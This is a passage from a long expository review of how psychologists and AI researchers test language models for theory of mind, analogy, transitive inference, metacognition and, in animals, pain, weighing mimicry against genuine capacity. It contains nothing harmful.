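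In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for what the player might expect. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not significantly different. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 because it shirked about 95% of the time. When it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before each move, its average rose to 0.556.

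A higher payoff on its own is weak evidence that a model understood its opponent, even when the improvement looks like mentalization, as it does here. DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when they had to make predictions, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models switch more often.

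The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not reason about the player, and the most sophisticated took the player's own reasoning into account. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z because models tend to favour some of the usual options. GPT-5 earned more than people against every opponent. It also did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

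This is much harder to explain by memorised stories. But GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds in every prompt, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. All three opponents were programs with fixed rules, so a player could beat them by working out the rules, without attributing beliefs to anyone. The games show that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent's strategy, but not how it would do on a new version of Sam's transparent bag.

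### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, turn the general worry about copying into a philosophical argument, starting with an example from biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds have learned to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because birds mistake them for monarchs. The pattern is a good sign of toxicity in a monarch, but in a viceroy mimicry explains it better than toxicity does. A viceroy may still be toxic, but showing this takes other evidence.

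Mimicry in this sense involves an original, a mimic and an audience that treats some visible feature of the original as a sign of an underlying property. A toy that says "hello" is a simple case. People who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone, but the toy makes the sound because its designers copied it from people for children to enjoy. The argument has three steps:

1. When copying for an audience best explains a visible feature, that feature is not normally enough to show that the mimic has the underlying property.
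2. Many AI systems, including language models, copy features that people treat as signs of consciousness.
3. So those features do not show that these systems are conscious, even though they would in a person.

The conclusion concerns the evidence, and leaves open whether any of these systems is in fact conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober place language models in the second step because the first stage of training rewards only a match with human text. A model's answers would change if people had written different texts about the same world, but not if the world were different and the texts were the same. A child who learns to call an object a "blicket" also copies an adult, but says the word because the child knows what the object is.

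In later training, rewarding human-sounding replies strengthens a model's mimicry, while rewarding correct answers or successful actions makes the model less of a pure mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober think mimicry is still the main reason current models produce text that people can interpret. It is unclear how long this will remain true, since developers now train models extensively on problems with checkable answers.

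### Why aliens and robots differ

Suppose an alien and a robot do equally well on the same tests. Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume that the alien is conscious unless there is a specific reason for doubt, but would not assume this of a robot built to mimic people. They base their assumption about the alien on a version of the Copernican principle, the idea that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe. If complex behaviour has evolved on many planets, humans would be strangely lucky to be the only conscious species.

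This assumption does not carry over to the robot, because its designers copied the behaviour from beings already known to be conscious. The doubt comes from how the behaviour arose, not from what the robot is made of, so it would also apply to an alien that had evolved to imitate humans. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that if an alien and a robot were identical in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would.

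The same reasoning applies to the false-belief test. An alien that had never encountered human writing could not have learned the Sally story from it, so its pass would be better evidence of the capacity than a language model's, even though Sober's point about common ancestry doesn't apply to the alien.

### Does the argument hold for capacities?

When the argument is applied to capacities, its first step holds for a single familiar test item. Completing the original Sally story correctly is poor evidence of theory of mind in a system trained to continue human texts. The step becomes weaker as the test becomes more demanding, because a capacity such as tracking beliefs affects what a system can do. Consciousness may not, or at least nobody agrees on what its effect would be.

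Suppose a model is tested on a thousand new stories in which what each character sees, hears and remembers varies independently, and it answers nearly all of them as a careful person would. It does so because its training rewarded resemblance to human writing, but that doesn't explain how it works out what a person would write about a new story. It might do this by keeping track of what each character knows. If so, the model acquired this capacity by learning to imitate human writing, and it uses the capacity to produce its answers.

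Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that the obvious way for an evolved creature to behave reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. They add that a mimic only has to satisfy its audience, and most audiences are easy to satisfy. A researcher who keeps inventing stories to expose shortcuts is harder to satisfy than a user who asks about one Sally story. The mimicry argument is therefore strong against a capacity claim based on a few standard items, but much weaker against one based on many good controls.

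Some evidence suggests that a model trained to imitate text can learn more than its surface patterns. Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity contained an accurate record of the board. A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. Gilestro (2026) estimates in *The Mimicry Trap* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model therefore can't have stored all of that text word for word. It could still have memorised the passages repeated most often, which probably include famous psychological tests.

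### When is an appeal to mimicry testable?

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, worries that people can dismiss any evidence of an ability by calling it mimicry. He describes a trap in which someone assumes that a certain kind of being can't have an ability, sees it do what would normally count as evidence of that ability, and keeps the assumption by reinterpreting the evidence as imitation. He discusses only intelligence and leaves consciousness aside.

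One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poetry was so accomplished that 18 prominent citizens examined her to check that she had written it. They confirmed that she had, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, not the wrongs involved.

In his view, a current example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's claim that language models have agency without intelligence. If intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models are described as processing only the form of a text, then nothing a model does could count as evidence that it is intelligent.

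Gilestro accepts that how a system was made is evidence about it, but asks how much other evidence this can outweigh. He imagines one of today's language models arriving on an alien probe with no record of its training, and suspects that many people would then take its behaviour more seriously. They might, but if the model answered questions about Sally in fluent English, that would be strong evidence that somebody had trained it on human texts.

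He similarly argues that it is reasonable to check for contamination, meaning whether particular test items were in the training data, but not to dismiss every result because a model learned from data, since people also learn from teachers and books. The comparison with education is imperfect, because few children who take a false-belief test have read other versions of it with the answers. The amount of overlap between the test and the training data matters, and researchers can try to measure it.

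Gilestro asks sceptics to say, before seeing a test's result, what would count as more than mimicry, so that they can't dismiss every result. The criterion has to be testable, and it has to count equally when a person or an animal meets it.

An experiment with bumblebees shows that a test can check whether a subject is only copying. Loukola and colleagues let bees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward. The demonstrator moved a ball from further away, but the observers rolled the one closest to the target. If they had only been copying, they would probably have moved the same ball as the demonstrator.

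A sceptic about theory of mind in language models could similarly predict that a model that imitates familiar stories will do much worse than people on new stories where the familiar answer is wrong, and that its errors will tend towards that answer. GPT-4's 20% score on the transparent containers fits this prediction, which supports the imitation explanation for that 2023 model. If a newer model matched people on a large set of unpublished altered stories, the sceptic would have to give up this explanation or propose another that makes a different prediction.

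One such test would not settle the question. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to Kosinski, recommends combining several kinds of evidence and testing for associative learning, as animal researchers do. Researchers would also have to keep writing new stories. Ullman declined to publish a program that generates altered stories because a model could train on its output. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers because his paper would probably cause the same problem.

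## Can a model fail a test and still have the capacity?

A language model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the capacity being tested, just as a dog may search the wrong place only because a moving container distracted it. How strongly a failure suggests that a system lacks the capacity depends on how often systems with the capacity fail the same test, and nobody knows that rate for an unfamiliar system.

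In the earlier worked example, 10% of systems with the capacity and 95% of systems without it fail, and a failure lowers the probability of the capacity from 0.50 to 0.10. If 60% of the capable systems fail for unrelated reasons, it falls much less:

P(capacity | fail) = 0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

A pass on the same test would still raise the probability to 0.89, because few systems that lack the capacity pass it. A pass can therefore be good evidence of the capacity even when the test is so awkward for models that a failure is poor evidence against it.

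Millière and Rathkopf think researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about models passing tests without having the capacity being tested. They describe three kinds of obstacle that could make a capable model fail: auxiliary task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network.

### Demands outside the capacity

A test of grammar may require the test-taker to understand a question about grammar, which is a separate skill. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of this demand on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All 13 had been trained only to predict text, with no further training to act as assistants.

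The test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Hu and Frank first compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences. They then put both sentences in a prompt, asked which was more grammatical, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They tried both orders, so a model that always preferred "1" would score 50%.

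The models generally did better with the first method. Models from two of the five families scored barely above chance when asked directly. The gap between the methods tended to shrink as models grew, though for grammar this trend was only just significant (p = 0.046).

Hu and Frank also compared choosing an answer from a list with producing it, using number puzzles from Taylor Webb's analogy experiments and trick questions about prices. Those results are harder to interpret because a model that can't solve a problem will sometimes pick the right option by luck but will almost never produce it, so part of the gap may come from guessing. The grammar result avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% on both methods. Its smaller weakness is that a model could pick "that chair" simply because "that chairs" is rare in print.

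Removing a demand is different from making the test easier. In an arithmetic test, using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic easier, while replacing a story about apples with bare figures removes the need to interpret the story.

The way a model receives its input can also cause failures. A common number such as 100 or 99 may be a single token, which Voudouris and colleagues say leads to trouble with sums like 100100100 + 999999. If a program groups digits in threes from the left, it splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but leaves 567 whole, so the digits a person would add first, 4 and 7, are in different positions within their tokens. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse in which models became much better at arithmetic when the researchers reduced this problem, so the original wrong answers were weak evidence that the models could not add.

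Image input can cause similar failures. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell reports that OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini did badly when given the puzzles as images. In some cases a model described the intended rule correctly but produced the wrong grid, for example because it had misjudged the grid's dimensions. The correct description is independent evidence that the model had worked out the rule, so it is reasonable to blame the image processing.

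### Too little computation

A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation first. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers answering this way cannot solve many problems in which each step depends on the one before. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation before it answers.

One of their examples is an experimental model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, which can repeat its internal computation as many times as researchers choose before it produces any text. One test question is about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more repetitions on the same question, the same model favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.

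A change on one two-option item could be luck, but the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of repetitions. The model wrote no intermediate steps, so the improvement can't have come from helpful wording in its own reasoning.

It is less clear how much computation a fair test should allow. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. But a patient person with enough paper and detailed instructions could carry out almost any calculation without understanding what it was for, so "ideal" can't mean unlimited time and help. A claim about competence should specify the conditions, such as how much reasoning the model can write. A model may solve certain problems with a thousand tokens of reasoning but not with only ten.

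### Interference inside the network

A network can also contain a general method and still give wrong answers because another process interferes. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Nanda and colleagues found this in a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network memorised answers and also developed a circuit, a group of parts that work together, which could calculate any sum. For a while, the memorised answers still interfered with the network's performance on new sums. Later in training, the network lost the memorised answers, and the general method could then work without interference.

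Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that even a fully trained network can contain several circuits for modular addition, some more general than others, and that these circuits may interfere with each other. A tester who saw only a network's wrong answers might conclude that it had no general method.

This is probably the clearest example of a capacity that doesn't show in the score, because researchers could identify the method inside the network. It is also the furthest from an ordinary psychological test. The networks learned only one task, and it is unclear how often anything similar makes a large language model fail. Without evidence from inside the network, one could attribute almost any failure to interference.

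### Matching the conditions

A comparison can also be unfair because people received more help than the models. In the sentence "The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees visits are old", the verb "visits" has to agree with "bicyclist", even though "doctors" and "trees" are plural. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such nested sentences better than language models, which did worse than chance on the hardest kind.

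Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback on every answer, while the models had received only the beginning of each test sentence. Lampinen therefore put two or eight grammatical sentences, with different vocabulary, before each test sentence. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every kind of sentence when given two examples, and its error rate was below 10% for every kind when given eight.

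Eight examples without any nested sentences brought Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest kind of nested sentence well below the human rate, so the examples probably revealed an existing ability rather than teaching the structure. Eight sentences are also far too few to teach English grammar. Lampinen suggests that they mainly showed the model what sort of text to continue. Its training data included hurried forum comments and deliberately ungrammatical jokes, and half a sentence alone doesn't show that the tester wants careful writing.

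Lampinen also reanalysed the human results, looking only at the first time each person saw each structure after the practice trials. On the hardest structures, people were not clearly better than chance. They may have improved during the experiment, but each of the 55 participants saw the key structure only five times, and the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

The comparison is imperfect because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences while the models chose between English verb forms. Examples also do not always make models perform as well as people. In a later study by Misra and colleagues, which Lampinen cites, examples helped models infer that a thing has the properties of its category, but the models remained less reliable than people.

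Experimenters should therefore give people and models comparable instructions and examples, and make it equally clear in both cases that the goal is to answer correctly. Lampinen adds that experimenters who refined their materials on human volunteers may need to refine the model's prompt with similar care.

The same procedure can place different demands on people and models. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapted five experiments in which people have little time to think, and so did not let the models reason step by step. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, where the player has to infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. People usually get 70–80% right, while six open models got between 27% and 44%. But it is hard to say whether preventing a model from writing out steps is as severe a restriction as making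 a person hurry.

The same paper describes a test in which the procedure favoured the models. They could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people can repeat about seven digits. A person sees the digits briefly and has to remember them, but the model still has them in its prompt.

### The dispute over letter strings

The longest argument over an auxiliary demand concerns letter-string puzzles. If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m. In Webb's 2023 experiments, GPT-3 outscored 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. Critics suspected it was relying on familiar patterns in the alphabet.

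Damian Hodel and Jevin West's *Response* (2023) introduced larger gaps between letters and a shuffled alphabet that the solver could see. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea more systematically, using 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved. In one, b and u swap places, so the letter after a is u. They also used "alphabets" of symbols such as % and &.

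On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models' scores fell sharply, especially with symbols. The gap was smaller on puzzles with an added complication, such as a reversed string, where people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. Webb and colleagues argued that solving puzzles with a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, which involves counting, and that language models are known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and solved 70 of 120 puzzles, an accuracy not significantly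 different from people's. It did much worse without code.

GPT-4's remaining mistakes also resembled human ones. In 46% of them, it followed a simpler rule that fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to put the letters in order. People did the same in 39% of their mistakes.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver who notices that the last letter has changed to the next one in the alphabet only has to find the next letter again. When tested on this step alone, GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter, and it gave the correct preceding letter 97% of the time when the alphabet had been altered at that point. Millière and Rathkopf partly side with Webb. They think people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but have less trouble doing so because they can look back at the alphabet.

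Counting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the simplest puzzles, the models did worst on the symbol alphabets, which had only ten symbols and so required less counting than a 26-letter alphabet. Interference from the ordinary alphabet doesn't explain this result either, since the symbols have no familiar order.

The experiment with code also changed more than one thing. Without code, GPT-4 had instructions to give only the answer, but with code it usually reasoned step by step as well, so the improvement may have come partly from extra computation. Code also turned the letters into numbers. In Hodel and West's alphabet, the change from b f z t to b f z n becomes a change from 6 7 8 9 to 6 7 8 10, a much more familiar pattern. If GPT-4 had been relying on familiar patterns, as the critics suspected, code would have helped it do so.

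One detail does support the counting explanation. In ten of the puzzles, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It answered nine incorrectly after failing to use code to measure the gap, and answered the tenth correctly after measuring the gap with code.

Lewis and Mitchell found another weakness that seems to have little to do with counting. Webb's number puzzles are grids of digits with one cell left blank, always the last one. Lewis and Mitchell tried two changes, replacing the digits with symbols and moving the blank to a random position:

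| Version of the puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |

In a separate check on a simple grid, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions, so it had probably not misread the format. The new position could still be an auxiliary demand, because when the blank comes last, the answer continues the text, which is what a language model first learns to do. But that would also be a reason to suspect that the original format made GPT-4 look more capable than it was.

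### Later results on analogies

Results since then have been mixed. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four newer models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models again did badly compared with people on the altered versions. But the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies that involve meaning, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B did not.

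Small models can now solve some of the basic puzzles. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Qwen 3-4B and a Gemma model with the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both largely solved puzzles that replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. They did worse on puzzles that replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet. In those puzzles, Gemma always copied the unchanged last letter but got the new first letter right only 24% of the time. It seems to have had trouble stepping backwards through the alphabet, which a total score would not have shown.

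Models still struggle with more distant analogies. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites work in which models recognised analogous stories when they were also superficially similar, but struggled when they were not. *ARCANA* (2026) uses puzzles that relate real objects or physical events to changes in an abstract grid. People solved them reliably, and a range of language models did noticeably worse. Guiding a model to reconsider its concepts and reflect on its answers solved several puzzles that direct prompting had not. Some of the failures therefore depended on the prompting, though it is unclear how much of the solution came from the guidance rather than the model.

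It is also unclear how the leading models of 2026 would do on the altered alphabets. They can reason at length, and many can run code, so they should solve most of the puzzles if trouble with counting or a lack of computation caused the earlier failures. As with Ullman's stories, success would be harder to interpret, because altered puzzles have been public since 2023.

### When is the excuse legitimate?

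Linguists have long distinguished competence from performance. Lampinen mentions the old complaint that this distinction makes claims about competence impossible to refute, because a defender can always blame a failure on something other than a lack of competence.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. People can know a language without being able to answer questions about its grammar, so Hu and Frank's example clearly meets the second condition. The letter-string puzzles are a less clear case. Webb and colleagues treat working with positions in an unfamiliar alphabet as separate from analogical reasoning, while Lewis and Mitchell think that applying an idea like "next" to unfamiliar material is exactly what the puzzles should test. More data won't settle how broadly to define "analogical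 reasoning", but each side can say which narrower ability it means.

It is easier to test whether a demand lowers performance, because if it does, a capable model should do better without it. Someone who blames the demand for a failure should be willing to accept the result of that test either way. In the earlier example, the probability that the model had the capacity fell to 0.39 after it failed. Suppose the tester then removes the demand, so that only 10% of systems with the capacity now fail, while 95% of those without it still do. If results on the two versions are independent among systems with the capacity, and among those without it, a second failure lowers the probability to 0.06, while a pass raises it to 0.92.

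But the help must not give away the answer. If it lets 60% of the systems without the capacity pass, a pass raises the probability that a system has the capacity only from 0.39 to 0.49. Telling GPT-4 that a character recognises what is in a transparent container gave away too much. Lampinen's examples without nested sentences are better help, because the model still has to work out the structure being tested.

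Researchers who excuse a model's failures should also question its successes. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on 18 puzzles that asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 (72%) when it came second. People scored 78% either way. A defender of the model might attribute the lower score to a performance error, while a critic might attribute the higher one to luck, because GPT-4 favoured the first option. The average over both orders, 86%, is a fairer measure than either score.

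Webb and colleagues' counting explanation meets these standards fairly well, since they named a specific demand and tried to remove it. A better experiment would let the same model reason at equal length with and without code, and would include the symbol alphabets. If code made little difference once the model could reason at length, the earlier failures would look more like a limit on computation than a problem with counting.

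## What have animal tests shown when given to language models?

Animal tests don't rely on what the subject says about itself. This makes them attractive for language models, which can fluently describe almost any ability, even one they lack. But adapting a test for a language model can remove the part of the procedure that was supported by background knowledge about animals.

### How animals learn an order

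The best-studied example is transitive inference, which means concluding "A over C" from "A over B" and "B over C". Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* describes a version that uses photographs. An animal gets food for choosing hands (A) over a classroom (B), the classroom over bushes (C), the bushes over a highway (D), and the highway over a sunset (E). It then sees the classroom and the highway together for the first time. If it consistently chooses the classroom, it seems to have inferred the order.

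Researchers focus on B and D because each was correct in one pair and wrong in another. A always earned food and E never did, so an animal could prefer A to E without knowing anything about an order. Squirrel monkeys were the first animals to pass, at about the same rate as four-year-old children. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* reports some form of the ability in 20 or more species.

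The main rival explanation is reward history. Suppose a pigeon correctly chooses B 100 times and D 100 times during training. It soon learns that A is always rewarded, so it chooses B over A by mistake only five times. C is rewarded less consistently, so the pigeon chooses D over C by mistake 40 times. Choosing B has therefore been rewarded 95% of the time and choosing D only 71%, which is enough to explain a preference for B. Value transfer theory adds that B may gain some of A's value because the two appear together.

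Researchers can test this explanation by giving animals extra training on D and E, intended to make D's record better than B's. In one such experiment, cited in *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility*, the animals still chose B. Honeybees, however, showed no preference between B and D after training with smells, and *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* explains their behaviour by reward history alone. Individual pigeons may differ from one another. According to Drake University's *relational learning* page, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired only the pigeons that had not been relying on reward values.

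Researchers knew to check for reward history because animals learn by association, and they can use the record of each animal's choices to work out how much that history could have helped.

### GPT-4o takes the test

*Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) recommends five principles from animal cognition research, including designing controls as an opponent of the hypothesis would and checking that subjects still succeed when the materials change. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules instead of a general matching rule.

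Rane and colleagues also recommend studying how a subject fails, not just how often, and separating claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism. Meerkats, for example, give young pups injured prey to practise on. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. The last principle is to adapt the test to what the subject can do, since a test that a fish can't physically take reveals nothing about its mind.

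They applied these principles to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. In most versions of their test, the prompt stated every neighbouring pair, using "bigger than" or ">", and GPT-4o then had to answer questions about other pairs. The final version was closer to the animal procedure. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and learned only whether its choice was "correct" or "incorrect". The seven words formed six neighbouring pairs, and GPT-4o saw each pair ten times before it was given new combinations.

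| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three or four items, order stated | 100% |
| Seven animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Seven words, order learned from feedback | 40% (chance is 50%) |

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. Its success in their tests did depend heavily on the format, but two of the lower scores need closer examination.

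In the feedback version, the trained pairs don't logically imply the answer counted as right, just as rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. GPT-4o would have had to guess that the correct choices followed an order, which many animals behave as if they do. Failing to guess this makes GPT-4o different from those animals, but it isn't an error of deduction. GPT-4o also learned each pair within three to five trials, making so few mistakes that B and D would have had nearly equal reward records. Even the reward-history shortcut might therefore not have helped it much.

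People show a drop similar to the one with reversed animals. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 99 people statements about which of two animals was heavier and asked them to answer according to the statements. About half of the participants received statements that followed a shuffled order instead of the real one. This group was less accurate, especially when the answer contradicted what they knew about the animals. If a conflict with prior knowledge lowers human accuracy too, a model's lower score under the same kind of conflict is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

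### Distance between the items

Animals and people often find it easier to compare B and F in an ordered series than B and D, because more items separate B and F. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect. Rane and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o whenever the prompt stated the order. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports the same effect in a small network trained only on neighbouring pairs. A system can therefore show the effect without having a mind much like an animal's, so the effect alone doesn't show that GPT-4o orders items as animals do.

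Russin and colleagues explain why the effect can also run the other way. A system that has stored each item's rank can simply compare two ranks. If each stored rank is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, the chance of a correct answer for two items d places apart is:

P(correct) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, accuracy is 76% for items two places apart and 98% for items six places apart. A system that instead reasons through the premises one at a time has more chances to go wrong as the distance grows. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of two steps succeeds 90% of the time and a chain of six succeeds 74% of the time.

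Forty people learned the order of seven items from feedback, and were then more accurate on pairs further apart in that order. When they had to work out the order of new items from relations shown on a screen, they were slower and less accurate on pairs further apart. Russin and colleagues found a similar combination in 15 of 18 language models, which compared familiar items, such as countries by population, more accurately when the items were further apart, but became less accurate with distance when comparing people's heights from invented facts.

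The researchers know of no animal that has shown the reversed effect. On this test, language models resemble people more than they resemble pigeons or monkeys. But GPT-4o did better on distant pairs even with random strings, where stepwise reasoning should have made it do worse. The way the prompt presents the order may matter, or different models may use different strategies.

Experiments on the internal activity of one model support the distinction. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Russin and colleagues erased the part of the activity that encoded familiar rankings. Accuracy on those rankings fell, but the model could still reason through new statements. Disabling 32 of the components that read relations from the prompt had roughly the opposite effect. These interventions, which are similar in role to the brain lesions in pigeons, are much better evidence of how the model gets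 its answers than a high score would be.

### Knowing when to pass

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states. To test it in animals, researchers vary the difficulty of a memory or perception task and let the animal decline some trials. An animal that mostly declines the trials it would have got wrong may be using an internal signal of uncertainty, or it may have learned to avoid stimuli that look difficult. Experimenters have to distinguish between these explanations.

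*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the idea so that it didn't rely on what models say about themselves. Models' training text contains many examples of people expressing doubt, which a model can reproduce without consulting any signal of its own. The study first recorded how models answered difficult science and general-knowledge questions. In the "Delegate Game", a model could then answer a question or leave it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it tended to get wrong.

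Many models did this to some extent, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length. But the partial correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3 for any of 17 models on any of four question sets, so it accounted for at most about 9% of the variation left after the controls.

Being right is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For some models Ackerman could also use the probabilities of the possible answers, and measure how spread out they were by their entropy:

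H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a question with four options, H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 when all four are equally likely. The best model's decisions had a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 with H, so some internal signal related to the probabilities seems to have influenced them.

Outward cues were often at least as influential, and models sometimes used them badly. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever earned a higher team score than either it or its teammate would have earned alone.

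Unlike a monkey, a language model can also take the shortcut of predicting what a typical person would find difficult. Ackerman therefore had models estimate what share of college-educated people would know each answer, and controlled for this estimate where the probabilities were available. This control is well suited to language models, but it doesn't rule out every other shortcut, because developers may have trained a model to expect trouble with certain kinds of question.

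Ackerman's other test, the "Second Chance Game", draws on research into whether animals can anticipate their own future behaviour, as when a chimpanzee selects a tool for later. A model sees a question again and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, even if it was right. The prompt doesn't show that answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to anticipate what it would normally say and choose something else.

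Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version in which the earlier response had supposedly been lost:

lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. On both multiple-choice question sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed a lift that these strategies did not explain.

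Ackerman's conclusion that the models had limited metacognition is reasonable if metacognition means using information about one's own likely answers. The results don't show whether being unsure feels like anything to a model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the weak results may understate what current models can do.

### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Pain is harder to test for than transitive inference because it involves sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as well as behaviour. Many animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damaging stimuli, but these can trigger a reflex without any feeling. People, for example, pull a hand away from a hot stove before they have time to decide to.

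Researchers can look for more than a reflex by testing for a motivational trade-off. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, which protect them from predators, and they rarely leave one without another to move into. They also prefer some kinds of shell to others. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave crabs increasingly strong electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs left a preferred kind of shell at 17.7 volts on average and a less preferred kind at 15.0 volts.

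A simple reflex would not depend on how much the crab liked its shell. The type of shell might have affected how the shock reached the crab, but a later experiment changed the value of staying without changing the shell. When the water smelled of a predator, 41% of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80% when it smelled of something else and 95% when it had no added smell.

Crabs that had stayed in their shells through weaker shocks were also quicker to approach a new shell, even when the researchers offered it a day after the shocks. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, found that shore crabs avoided a dark shelter where they had received a shock, but less so when the light outside was bright. The shock was no longer happening, so the crabs had to remember it to do this.

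Elwood considers these results consistent with pain but not proof of it. Inferring pain from a trade-off relies on what crabs share with us: nervous systems, bodies that can be damaged, and an evolutionary history of pressure to avoid damage. In people, pain helps to settle conflicts between avoiding harm and getting something else, so it could plausibly do the same in crabs. But crabs are much less similar to us than rats are, because rat brains are built on the same plan as ours.

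### Points against a pain in words

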